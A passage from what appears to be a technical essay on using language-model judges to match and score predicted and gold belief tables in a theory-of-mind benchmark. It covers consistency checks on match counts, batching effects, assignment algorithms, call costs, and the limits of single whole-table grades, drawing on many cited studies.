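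Some evidence from a related task, ontology matching, suggests that language models struggle with this. Ontology matching means finding corresponding concepts in two differently organized collections of data. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues in which prompting alone failed on pairs where one concept was broader than the other. A compound row relates to each gold row it covers in a loosely similar way. The analogy is limited because concepts in an ontology are short labels, while beliefs are full sentences with background context.

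The full judge prompt adds a list of criteria for good output and three worked examples. The list repeats the instructions to prefer one-to-one matches and to leave doubtful rows unmatched. The paper prints the list but not the examples, which may well settle some of the ambiguous cases above. Together, the list and examples raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders by only 0.2 percentage points, again on the zero-or-nonzero measure. They may have helped more with how many matches the judge gives compound rows, which that measure doesn't capture.

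### Counting both ways and copying the tables

In step 7, the judge gives the gold counts, based on the same decisions as the predicted counts. This is hard because the output has no place to record those decisions. The judge writes the predicted table first, with a count for each row. When it reaches the gold table, it has to recover which pairs those counts stood for, unless it listed them earlier in its reasoning. In the example, it might give p1 a count of 2 but later give a match only to g2.

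The judge must also reproduce every row of both tables in the original order. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, tested this kind of copying on its own by asking eleven models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into computer code. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied 100 numbers perfectly every time, but no model produced a complete list of 300 in any run. Their explanation is that a language model has no counter to mark its place in a list, so it has to work out from the text so far which items it has already written, and this gets harder as the list grows.

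The experiment gives no error rate for belief tables, because random digits are harder to copy than sentences and OmniToM's two tables together usually have between 30 and 60 rows. Still, a tiny error rate per row can affect a large share of tables. When Llama-3.3 70B copied lists of 100 numbers, it got 99.7% of the numbers right but the entire list right in only two thirds of the runs.

When the rows are sentences, the judge is more likely to reword them fluently. It might return "Xiao Gang moves the shirt to the drawer" where the model had written "he". A person would see no problem, but software that looks up rows by their text would not find this one. The comparison with human graders has this weakness because it includes only rows with both a human decision and a judge decision. If the judge drops a row or rewrites it too heavily to be matched, the row is left out instead of being counted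 as a disagreement.

If the judge leaves out a row, the effect on the score depends on how the software counts predicted rows. If it counts the rows in the judge's output, losing p3 raises Bob's precision from 3/4 to 3/3. If it counts the rows in the original table, p3 is still an unmatched row and precision stays at 3/4.

The output format is also a problem, because the judge returns comma-separated tables and some beliefs contain commas. One gold row contains the belief "Mingfeng, Xiaoyu, and Xiaolin are good friends". Software that splits lines at commas will find five columns in that row instead of three, unless the judge puts the belief in quotation marks. The written instructions don't mention quotation marks, though the examples may show them. The software can easily avoid the problem by taking the actor from before the first comma and the count from after the last one.

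### Verdicts that depend on neighboring rows

A judge may also read a row differently because of the other rows in the same call. The closest evidence comes from graders that check an answer against a list of criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared grading each criterion in a separate call with grading the whole list in one call, with at most ten criteria per answer. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of the criteria, but only 36% of the conversations had matching verdicts on every criterion. Repeating an evaluation with a different random seed changed at most 2% of verdicts, so chance explains little of the difference. In one case, reordering the list alone reversed a verdict.

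These numbers measure consistency, so a changed verdict may be a better one, and they come from a smaller model than GPT-5. Still, when a fairly modest share of the verdicts on individual items change, most of the gradings can change too, and a belief table has more rows than these lists had criteria.

Unwanted influence between items is harder to detect in table matching than in a checklist. Checklist criteria are independent, so any influence of one on another is an error. Step 5 deliberately makes rows depend on each other, because p3 should get 0 only when p2 is present. The output looks equally orderly whether deleting p2 changes the count for p3, which follows the rule, or the count for p4, which is an error.

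*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* also cites experiments by Parciak and colleagues in which prompts that compared one element with a set of candidates did better than prompts that compared isolated pairs or covered every combination at once. Asking about each pair separately therefore isn't obviously the remedy. OmniToM's call is closest to the design that covers every combination, although the actor column divides the problem into smaller groups.

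### Rows with two or more matches

GPT-5 found two or more matches for 4.3% of rows, compared with 1.3% for the human annotators. The two figures describe different sets of rows, so the higher rate may not mean that GPT-5 over-matches.

The human figure includes gold rows. The 21 gold tables in the human comparison had about 390 rows, and annotators compared each table with six predictions, so gold rows account for roughly 2,340 of the 4,715 rows they graded. Even if all 62 rows with several matches were predicted rows, they would make up about 2.6% of the predicted rows, still well below GPT-5's 7.8% for the same three models in the full benchmark.

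The models also seem to have split their predictions into rows differently in the human comparison and the full benchmark. By the same arithmetic, predictions in the human comparison averaged about 19 rows, nearly the same number as the gold tables. In the full benchmark, the same three models wrote about 12 rows per story, while the gold tables had 25. One would expect shorter tables there because the benchmark prompt doesn't tell models to split compound statements. A perfectly accurate judge would then find more compound rows in the benchmark than the annotators found in their sample.

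The differences between models fit this explanation. Here are the seven open-weight models, all tested on the same stories:

| Model | Predicted rows | Share with two or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 7,223 | 12.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 8,785 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 9,049 | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 10,471 | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 13,694 | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 14,601 | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19,951 | 1.2% |

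Gemini-2.5 Flash, which writes even longer tables, has a share of 0.5%. The three models with the shortest tables are the only ones above 10%. Qwen3 32B probably puts more beliefs into each row than Gemini Flash.

An overly generous judge would also produce this pattern. When a predicted table is short, many gold rows have no partner, so the judge has more chances to match one to a predicted row that only partly fits. The published counts don't show which explanation is right, so a person would have to read a sample of Qwen's rows with two or more matches and check whether each matched gold row captures a distinct part of the predicted row.

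Qwen3 32B's rows have 1,466 matches beyond the first, compared with 22,343 gold rows. Even if all these extra matches were wrong, recall over all the stories together would fall by at most 6.6 percentage points.

The 37 rows with four matches, 15 of them from Qwen3 32B, matter less. A row can contain four beliefs, and if it does, the judge read it correctly and broke only the counting rule. Removing one match from each row would change at most 37 of the roughly 200,000 gold-row verdicts used to score the nine models.

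### A check that needs no human labels

The two columns of counts describe the same pairs, so they have to agree. Let e(p, g) be 1 if the judge matched predicted row p with gold row g, and 0 otherwise. The MatchCount of p is the sum of e(p, g) over all gold rows, and the MatchCount of g is the sum over all predicted rows. Adding up each column gives:

Σ MatchCount(p) = Σ Σ e(p, g) = Σ MatchCount(g)

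Both totals are the number of matched pairs. Since a pair can't join two different actors, the totals must also be equal for each actor. If they differ, no set of pairs could have produced the counts, and the judge has made a mistake.

For Bob's rows, the correct total is 4 on each side. This is what several errors would do:

| Error by the judge | Predicted total | Gold total | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
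| None | 4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| p3 also gets a match; g4 stays at 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| p3 also gets a match; g4 rises to 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| p1 gets 1, but g2 and g3 both keep their match | 3 | 4 | 0.71 |
| p1 gets 1 and g3 gets 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| p4 also matches g6 | 5 | 5 | 0.79 |
| g1 is missing from the output | 4 | 4 | 0.77 |

The last F1 assumes that the software counts the rows the judge returned. The totals differ for only two of the six errors, and one of those doesn't affect the score. The check detects inconsistencies in the judge's records, so a judge that misreads a belief and records the misreading consistently will pass.

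Comparing totals for each actor is better than comparing them for the whole table. Suppose the judge matches Bob's wrong row "The object is in the safe" with Alice's gold row. The predicted total is then one too high for Bob and the gold total is one too high for Alice, so the two errors cancel out over the whole table.

Counts can be impossible even when both sides have the same total. For example, one actor's predicted rows might have counts of 3 and 0, and the gold rows 2 and 1. Both sides add up to 3, but the first predicted row would need three different gold partners, and only two gold rows have any match. So software should also check that no count is larger than the number of matched rows on the other side.

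Two more tests are just as easy to run. Comparing the returned rows with the originals finds missing or altered text, including the missing g1 in the table above. Shuffling the rows within each actor and grading the story again shows whether the verdicts depend on position. This takes a second call, but a large change in F1 would reveal instability that the totals can't show.

Researchers can send a story that fails the equal-sums check back to the judge, and the failure rate would be worth publishing alongside the scores. Bawatneh and colleagues publish a distribution for the predicted rows only, and their list of released files includes no judge outputs. Finding out how often GPT-5's totals disagree would therefore require running the grading again.

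### What the counts conceal

Even counts that pass every test don't show which rows the judge paired. Suppose a model reproduces all six of Bob's gold rows and the judge returns a 1 beside each of the twelve rows. Six rows can be paired with six others in 720 ways, all of which give these counts, but only one of them is right. Alice's eight rows can be paired in 40,320 ways.

In that case the score is correct whichever pairing the judge used. But the pairing matters when one prediction is wrong. If a model writes "Alice thinks the object is in the safe" under Bob and g5 has a count of 1, the judge may have accepted the wrong location, or it may have matched g5 with some other row. Anyone correcting the grade first has to guess which of these happened.

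Numbering the rows would solve this. Software could add the numbers before the call, and the judge could return the numbers of each predicted row's gold partners. The software would then compute both columns of counts, so their totals would always agree, and the judge would not have to copy any sentences. The judge would still misread some rows, but a person could find each mistake by looking at the pair.

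## Separating judgments of meaning from the assignment of rows

Once the rows have numbers, software can do the counting and also assign the rows. The judge then decides only whether two rows mean the same thing, and code determines which matches count. Code reliably tracks which gold rows are already taken, and anyone can rerun it with a different rule. However, it depends on the judge's output, which in some designs contains too little information for the code to assign the rows.

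### A yes or no without a partner

*KnowledgeBerg* splits the predicted and gold lists at commas, semicolons and line breaks, removes duplicates, and pairs items that are identical apart from capitals, spacing and final punctuation. The judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then receives the gold list and the unpaired predictions. It returns "true" for each prediction that is equivalent to any gold item, and "false" in uncertain cases. Code then greedily assigns the accepted predictions to gold items one-to-one, making one choice at a time and never revising it.

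The judge never reports which gold item an answer matches. One benchmark question asks for the parts of the alimentary tract, and the gold list has eight: mouth, pharynx, esophagus, stomach, small intestine, large intestine, rectum and anus. Suppose a model answers "mouth, stomach, gullet, food pipe". The first two match exactly. "Gullet" and "food pipe" are both everyday names for the esophagus, so the judge correctly returns "true" for each.

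The code now has two accepted predictions, six free gold items and no information connecting them. The paper's rule of giving priority to exact matches doesn't help, because those are already paired. If the code takes any free gold item for each prediction, the model gets credit for four items, including one its output doesn't cover. Its F1 is then 2 × 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.67, instead of the 0.50 it should get for the three items its output does cover.

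Judging each prediction yes or no is enough to calculate precision if repetitions may count. It isn't enough for recall, which depends on which gold items the model covered. Asking the judge to return the number of the matching gold item would fix this with almost no extra work. The resulting error in recall is probably rare for lists of official names, but belief tables contain many near-duplicate rows. *KnowledgeBerg* does not compare its judge with human graders, and says only that the judge may introduce a bias that depends on the model used.

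### Pairing by shared words

In *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), code pairs predicted items with gold items before the judge sees them. The benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a certain award. The code computes the word overlap between each predicted item and each gold item, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. It then finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total overlap.

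The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, evaluates one assigned pair at a time. Predictions without a partner automatically count as wrong. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran chose this design because judging every possible pair separately would take about n² calls for lists of n items, while judging only the assigned pairs takes at most n. They had also found that judging a whole list at once correlated poorly with human evaluation.

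For belief tables, the weak point is the pairing. Suppose the gold table has two rows for the world, and a model writes one correct row and one wrong one. These are the overlaps:

| Predicted row | Bob leaves the room | Alice moves the object to the safe |
|---|---|---|
| Bob goes out | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Bob enters the room | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The model's row "Bob goes out" belongs with the gold row "Bob leaves the room", but that assignment has a total overlap of only 0.47. Pairing the gold row with the model's wrong row, "Bob enters the room", gives a total of 0.75, so the algorithm chooses that instead. The judge rejects the pair. "Bob goes out" shares no words with the remaining gold row, so it is left unpaired and never reaches the judge. The model scores 0 instead of 0.50, even though the judge made no mistake.

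Faulty assignments are rare in ListQA itself. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 3,313 assignments by hand and found 99.7% of them correct. They explain that the items are short names, dates and titles, which people rarely paraphrase. The figure somewhat overstates the method's reliability, because roughly seven in ten of these predictions were wrong answers, and most of those had no correct match to miss. But even if all ten faulty assignments had involved correct answers, they would have affected only about 1% of them.

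Human graders marked the same 3,313 items as correct or incorrect, and the judge agreed with them on 92.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79. This is good evidence that the judge can grade lists of names, but little evidence that it can grade sentences, where the same belief can appear in quite different words.

Comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, would help with some paraphrases, but in ListQA, switching to embeddings changed the average scores by less than 0.002. In belief tables, embeddings could also match a claim with its negation. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, warn that "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" are likely to have very similar embeddings.

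If the items have a position in a text, code can pair them by position. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) does this for models that mark errors in translations. A predicted error may match a gold error if the two marked passages share at least one character, and the code makes as many pairs as it can. No judge checks the meaning, so two different complaints about the same word would count as a match. The paper also defines an exploratory alternative in which GPT-5.4 matches the errors. Belief rows have no position in a text, so a judge has to compare their meaning.

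### Judging every pair

The safest way to avoid losing a paraphrase is to judge every possible pair before assigning any of them. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chinese court cases. A model writes the reasoning and ruling of a case, and the benchmark compares the result with the real judgment. For some scores, Qwen3-Plus first turns both texts into lists, such as a list of the issues in dispute.

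The same model then receives both lists with a number on every item. It labels each possible pair as equivalent, partially equivalent or not equivalent, all in one call. Code converts the labels to weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 and finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total weight, W. With m gold items and n predicted items, the score is:

F1 = 2W / (m + n)

The prompt tells the judge to consider each pair independently. The code can easily detect a missing pair by checking the judge's output against the list of expected pairs.

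Makaiová and colleagues compare factual claims extracted from comments on news articles, using a separate prompt for each pair of claims. The judge rates the similarity of the two claims from 0 to 4. They then average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, rather than taking the most likely one. The resulting continuous score helps the code choose between two plausible partners. The comments contain two or three claims on average, so comparing two sets of claims typically takes fewer than ten prompts.

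Both papers compare their method with human judgments, but neither comparison covers the whole procedure. For ChJGBench, three legal professionals labeled 150 pairs, and Hu and colleagues compared their majority label with the judge's. Kappa was 0.89 for administrative rulings, 0.82 for disputed issues and 0.70 for legal reasoning. The judge differed from the majority on 17 pairs, often because two lines of reasoning were both plausible or because one ruling gave more detail. The judge saw one pair at a time in this test but labels all pairs in a single call in the benchmark, so the test can't detect errors caused by the other items in the call.

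Makaiová and colleagues asked people to choose between whole sets of extracted claims. When the extracting models knew how many claims to return, scores based on Phi-4's judgments ranked four systems in the same order as people did. When the models didn't know the number, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest score but tied for first in people's choices. The researchers suspect that their score penalizes a wrong number of claims too heavily. The score can disagree with people in this way even if every individual match is right.

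### Greedy and optimal assignment

With the verdicts in hand, the code still has to choose between competing matches. Here is a made-up case with three rows on each side, all for the world. The judge is fairly lenient:

| Predicted row | g1: Bob leaves the room | g2: Bob is away when Alice moves the object | g3: Alice moves the object to the safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1: Bob is out of the room | yes | yes | no |
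| p2: Alice moves the object to the safe while Bob is away | no | yes | yes |
| p3: Bob walks out of the room | yes | no | no |

A greedy procedure works down the table and takes the leftmost free match in each row, so it pairs p1 with g1 and p2 with g2. When it reaches p3, g1 is already taken, so p3 and g3 are left unpaired. The two matches give an F1 of 0.67.

An optimal procedure finds all three matches. To match p3 with g1, it moves p1 from g1 to g2 and p2 from g2 to g3, which is free. Every row then has a partner, and F1 rises to 1. Chen and colleagues recommend the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, for finding the best one-to-one assignment. It also works when the matches have weights, and it takes a computer almost no time on tables of this size.

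The greedy result also depends on the order of the rows, so a model's score could change if it listed the same beliefs in a different order. If p3 came first in the predicted table, for example, the same procedure would find all three matches. With yes-or-no verdicts, a greedy procedure always finds at least half as many matches as the optimal one, but that is a weak guarantee for a benchmark where models score a few points apart.

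Optimal assignment doesn't correct for a lenient judge. The match between p1 and g2 is loose, since "Bob is out of the room" does not mention the object or the move. If a stricter judge rejected it, p1 and p3 could match only g1, so one of them would go unmatched and the best total would be two. The optimal procedure picks the combination that gives the model the most credit, so it will use a false "yes" whenever that adds a match. Weighting the matches reduces this problem if the judge gives loose ones a lower weight.

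### How many calls it takes

OmniToM typically has about 14 predicted rows and 25 gold rows to compare, which makes 350 pairs. Asking about each pair separately for nine models and 895 stories would take about 2.8 million calls, compared with about 8,000 for OmniToM's single-call design.

Grouping the rows by actor removes many of these pairs. Suppose the gold table has nine rows for the world and eight for each of two characters, and the predicted table has five, five and four. The number of pairs is then:

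5 × 9 + 5 × 8 + 4 × 8 = 117

This is a third of the original number, as expected with three groups of about the same size. The reduction is smaller if most rows belong to one actor. Grouping by actor also depends on matching the actors' names first. If code groups the rows by exact name, it will separate "Dad" from "Rebecca's father" and discard correct pairs before the judge sees them.

There are several options between one call and 350:

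| Design | Calls for 14 predicted and 25 gold rows |
|---|---|
| Label every pair in one call, as in ChJGBench | 1 |
| Pair by word overlap, then judge each assigned pair, as in ListQA | at most 14 |
| Judge each predicted row against all gold rows for its actor | 14 |
| Judge each pair separately, within actors | 117 |
| Judge each pair separately | 350 |

One call per predicted row looks like the best compromise for belief tables. The judge would see the predicted row with a numbered list of gold rows, and would return the numbers of all that match, or none. The code could then compute an optimal assignment from these answers, and the whole benchmark would take about 113,000 calls. The experiments by Parciak and colleagues mentioned earlier also favored comparing one element with a set of candidates. Pairing exact matches first, as *KnowledgeBerg* does, would save some calls.

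The difference in price is smaller than the difference in the number of calls. Every call for one actor contains the same instructions, story and gold rows, and only the predicted row changes. If the shared part comes first in the prompt, many services can cache it, which means they process it once and reuse the result.

### Evidence on one call and many

It is not entirely clear whether extra calls improve verdicts. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), nine open-weight models graded the same items alone and in random batches of 25. The tasks included rating the harm in social media comments and grading students' short answers. Putting an item in a different batch changed 11% to 22% of these decisions for the five smaller models and 6% to 15% for the four larger ones, which have 14 to 32 billion parameters. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed far fewer.

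Batching hardly changed the overall quality of the grading. On a standard measure of how well scores separate items that people put in different classes, the smaller models did between 0.033 worse and 0.010 better when grading in batches than when grading one item at a time. Batching raised some verdicts and lowered others, and the changes mostly canceled out. A benchmark could therefore report a sound average F1 even if many individual matches depended on which rows happened to share the prompt. This matters to anyone using the matches to see which beliefs a model missed.

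Voting doesn't solve the problem completely. When Xie and Alanwar graded every batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, more than half of the changes remained. On an easy task, judging whether product reviews were favorable, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed. They recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt and using a cache to recover most of the cost. In a belief table, the ambiguous items would be the near-matches, such as "Bob is out of the room".

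*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for separate calls. Its judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, either one criterion per call or all at once. Grading all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller judge more permissive. The judges were small, with 3 and 20 billion parameters, and the verdicts treated as correct came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not people.

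A comparison on a ranking task favors the single call. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), a paper about turning engineers' requirements into mathematical problems, had a model rank 15 items, once by comparing all 105 pairs and once in a single call. The correlation with the reference ranking was 0.85 for the pairs and 0.86 for the single call. The pairs cost $0.47 and took 42 minutes, while the single call cost $0.02 and took 98 seconds.

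Ranking benefits from seeing all the items together because each item's place depends on the others, whereas two sentences can be judged to mean the same thing without looking at the rest. Table matching is therefore closer to the grading studies, which give some reason to prefer separate calls, at least for difficult rows. But none of these experiments involved matching the rows of two belief tables, and most of their judges are much smaller than GPT-5. Running both designs on about a hundred OmniToM stories, with human labels for the rows on which they disagree, would settle the question at a modest cost.

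### Compound rows in a one-to-one assignment

Judging every pair does not by itself help with compound rows, because one-to-one assignment still keeps only one match for each row. If the model writes the single row "There is a box and a safe in the room" and the gold table has separate rows for the box and the safe, F1 for these rows is 0.67.

ChJGBench's labels can make this worse. For disputed issues, its prompt counts a pair as only partially equivalent if one item is broader than the other. By that rule, the compound row gets a weight of 0.5 with each gold row, the assignment keeps only one of the two pairs, and F1 falls to 0.33. Under ListQA's prompt, the judge must reject information that it can't validate against the gold item. Since the judge is given only one gold item, it may reject the compound row for mentioning the safe, and the model gets no credit. The prompt isn't entirely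 consistent, because one of its examples accepts an added birthday.

One remedy is to let a row keep several partners if each matches a different part of it. OmniToM already instructs its judge to do this, but the counts don't show whether the judge did. With numbered rows, the judge could also quote the words that express each gold row, which here are "a box" and "a safe". Code would then reject a second partner that relies on the same words as the first.

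For example, "Alice thinks the object is in the box" would not also match "Alice thinks Bob thinks the object is in the box", because it has no separate words for what Bob thinks. The check needs some tolerance, since two beliefs in one sentence often share a subject or a place. Assignment becomes easier if a predicted row may match any number of gold rows, because each gold row can then be assigned its best match among the predicted rows. However, if several predicted rows each express part of one gold row, it would still be assigned only one of them.

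Splitting the rows of both tables before matching handles both compound rows and fragments. ChJGBench does this when it extracts the lists. Its prompt for administrative rulings requires each item to be "one indivisible, atomic disposition" that keeps its object and any conditions. After splitting, the box and the safe would be two predicted rows, each matched to its own gold row, and F1 would be 1. Splitting also exposes rows that are only half right. If the model had written "There is a box and a lamp in the room", one of the new rows would be right and the other wrong.

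The splitting needs careful rules. "Alice thinks Bob saw the box and the safe" has to become two rows that both begin with "Alice thinks Bob saw", or Alice's belief about Bob could be recorded as a fact. "Xiao Li may swap offices if Xiao Hong persuades him" should stay whole, because the first half alone drops the condition. "Mingfeng, Xiaoyu, and Xiaolin are good friends" should also stay whole, because it describes a relationship among all three.

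Whether to split a statement into several claims is sometimes a matter of convention. Makaiová and colleagues treat "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist" as one claim if the source presents it as one unit, while another researcher might split it. Either choice can work if both tables follow it. The model that does the splitting should see only one table at a time, so that it can't adjust the predicted rows to fit the gold ones.

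Splitting adds only one call per table, but it also adds a new source of error. If it drops a row or the words "Alice thinks", the score changes before the judge has compared anything. Hu and colleagues report that Qwen3-Plus extracted information correctly in 99.4% of 5,000 tests, but those tests asked it to copy a specified answer from a text, which is much easier than deciding where one belief ends and the next begins.

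## Giving a whole table one score

A judge can also read the gold and predicted tables and return one number, such as 7 out of 10, without reporting any row matches. Evaluators then don't have to choose a matching constraint or check the judge's counts, but they can't see how the judge handled compound rows or repetitions.

Most evidence on single scores for whole tables comes from tables in documents. Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, model judges grade extracted tables almost as people do, but in the other, their scores help little in choosing the best version of a table.

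### Agreement with people on extracted tables

Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, tested software that extracts tables from PDF files. They built the PDFs from tables in scientific papers, so they could take exact gold tables from the papers' source code. Three people rated 518 pairs of gold and extracted tables on a scale from 0 to 10, judging whether the extraction had preserved the values, the headers and the links between them. Each pair's reference score was the average of the three ratings.

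Eight language models graded the same pairs on the same scale. The prompt had them first list up to five of the most significant errors and then give a grade. It also set a test: could someone who saw only the extracted table reconstruct everything in the original? If not, the grade should be low. Horn and Keuper repeated the experiment without the list of errors, and again with a one-line prompt that just asked for a rating. These are the correlations with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship:

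| Judge | Full prompt | Without listing errors | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-26b | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

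Older metrics did worse. The most common one, TEDS, treats a table as a tree of rows and cells and counts the edits d needed to turn one tree into the other:

TEDS = 1 − d / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with people's scores. GriTS, which compares tables as grids, reached 0.70 at best, and a third metric, SCORE, reached 0.64. All three compare cell text as strings, so a lost decimal point barely lowers the score. A harmless change in header layout can lower it a lot.

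Listing errors first helped seven of the eight judges, though often only slightly, and made Mistral-Small worse. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt.

Horn and Keuper helped the human raters find small errors in large tables by showing them possible differences that Claude Opus 4.6 had picked out. This may have biased the ratings in favor of Claude as a judge, and perhaps of other models that detect the same errors. Gemma-4-31b was only 0.01 behind Claude, so the hints can't explain much of Claude's own lead over the older metrics. The best judges also agreed with one another more closely than the human raters did, which suggests that they share some tendencies and may share some mistakes.

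### Using the score to steer revision

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) used a judge to guide revision. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted an image of a table into HTML. The same model then judged the HTML against the image, listing up to five errors and giving a score from 0 to 100. The error list went into the prompt for the next version, until each table had eight versions.

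The judge had no gold table, because someone extracting a table in practice wouldn't have one. Kim used the gold tables only afterwards, to compute TEDS for every version. The experiment covered 476 tables from financial reports and 272 from a mix of documents.

Most scores were close to the maximum. On the financial tables, 79.8% were 95 or higher, and the judge used only 12 different values in about 3,800 scores. When two versions of a table differed, they got the same score 49% of the time. Even when their TEDS differed by at least 0.05, they tied 42% of the time.

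Kim also tried a stricter prompt, telling the judge that earlier scores had been too high, to give separate percentages for correct cells and correct structure, and to count anything doubtful as wrong. The share of scores at 95 or above still rose, to 89.2%, and ties were as common as before. One likely reason is that a large table can contain several errors and still get a high percentage. A table with four wrong cells out of 100, for example, is 96% correct. The prompt did help a little when two versions got different scores, as the higher-scoring one also had the higher TEDS 65% of the time, up from 62%.

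Revision lowered the mean TEDS of the financial tables from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last, with 42% of the tables getting worse and 24% getting better. Keeping the version the judge scored highest still gave a mean 0.006 to 0.018 below that of the first version, depending on how Kim broke ties, although the best of the eight versions was 0.019 above the first. On the mixed documents, revision barely changed the average, and the judge's picks gained at most 0.007 of a possible 0.026.

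On 99 financial tables, the average loss was the same when the model got only a general instruction to improve its previous version, so the judge's comments were not the main cause of the decline. Rewriting a good table is risky in itself, and the score was too weak to show which rewrites to reject. Accepting a revision only if it scored at least 20 points higher produced a gain of 0.012 on the mixed documents, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results. On the financial tables, no margin did better than keeping the first version.

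These losses are measured in TEDS, which agreed only moderately with human judgments in Horn and Keuper's study. In one of Kim's examples, the gold table has a section label in an ordinary cell. The judge marked this layout as an error, and the next version turned the label into a header across the full width of the table. TEDS fell, but a reader might find the new version just as good. Kim did no human evaluation, so the experiment shows that the judge's feedback failed to bring tables closer to the gold format, but it is weaker evidence that the tables became less useful.

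### Why both results can hold

Kim's main explanation is that the judge had no gold table and had to rely on its own idea of good markup. Claude Opus 4.6 was a judge in both studies. When it had a gold table, its grades correlated with people's at 0.94. In Kim's experiment, on a subset of 75 tables, it gave the same score to both versions in a third of the differing pairs and favored the version with the higher TEDS in only 58% of the rest.

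The two studies also made different comparisons. Horn and Keuper compared grades across many tables and many systems, while Kim compared versions of the same table. A judge can be good at the first and poor at the second. In this made-up illustration, three models each write a belief table and then revise it:

| Model | People's grade, first version | People's grade, revised version | Judge's grade, both versions |
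|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6 | 9.0 | 10 |
| B | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

Across the six versions, the judge's scores have a 0.99 correlation with people's scores, and the judge ranks the three models correctly. But its scores don't show that only B's revision was an improvement, so using them to choose a version would be no better than choosing at random.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this pattern in chatbot answers. The analysis splits each score into two parts, which for tables would be:

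score of a version = average score for that table + deviation of that version

The overall correlation depends on both the average score for each prompt and the deviations from that average, but choosing among answers to the same prompt depends only on the deviations. When GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but the correlation between the deviations was only 0.27. Picking the answer it scored highest captured 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one. By the same measure, Kim's judge captured 24.5% on the financial tables and 19.4% on the mixed documents.

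A judge looks better when the answers it grades vary widely in quality. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the comparison, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. The systems in Horn and Keuper's study had average grades from 2.1 to 9.55, so easy cases probably account for part of the high correlations in that study too.

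Two other studies gave the judge a gold table and compared its grades with people's judgments, but it graded altered versions of one table. In *TabXEval* (Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues, 2025), a single grade from 0 to 10 had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the experts' ranking. *TabReX* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.49 for the same kind of grade. The missing gold table therefore can't fully explain Kim's result.

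Half of the altered versions in *TabReX* had the same content as the original, so the order in which people ranked them may be partly arbitrary. Even so, a method from *TabXEval* that aligns the rows, columns and cells before comparing them reached 0.80 on the same data. It also gave many versions identical scores. The models in both studies are old or small by current standards, and a better judge would probably narrow the gap. In a smaller comparison by Landesberg, GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible gain.

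A judge can also compare two versions directly instead of scoring each one, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. When Landesberg's judge chose between two answers, the captured gain rose from 21% to 61%. In Kim's experiment, the judge's choice agreed with TEDS only 48% to 49% of the time.

### What one grade hides in a belief table

Take the eight-row gold table for Alice and Bob, in which Bob wrongly believes the object is in the box. Here are three made-up predictions, each correct except for one error:

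| Error in the predicted table | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's belief that the object is in the box is missing | 7/7 | 7/8 |
| Bob believes the object is in the safe instead | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| An extra row has Bob believing that Alice moved the object | 8/9 | 8/8 |

A judge could reasonably give all three tables 8 out of 10, even though the first model left something out, the second failed the false-belief test, and the third gave Bob knowledge he couldn't have. Precision and recall distinguish missing content from invented content, and the row matches show that the error involves Bob.

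A single grade also can't be broken down later. Bawatneh and colleagues computed F1 separately for each order of belief and found that models recover narrated facts more reliably than characters' beliefs. One grade per table would have hidden this difference, which is one of the benchmark's main findings. About a third of the gold rows are narrated facts, so a model could get a respectable grade while doing badly on the characters' beliefs.

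Having the judge list five errors before grading restores some of this detail, but five are too few for most belief tables. A model with a recall of 0.6 on a story with 25 gold rows has missed ten. A longer list that named the actor and row for each error would be more useful, but to write it the judge would have to do most of the row matching.

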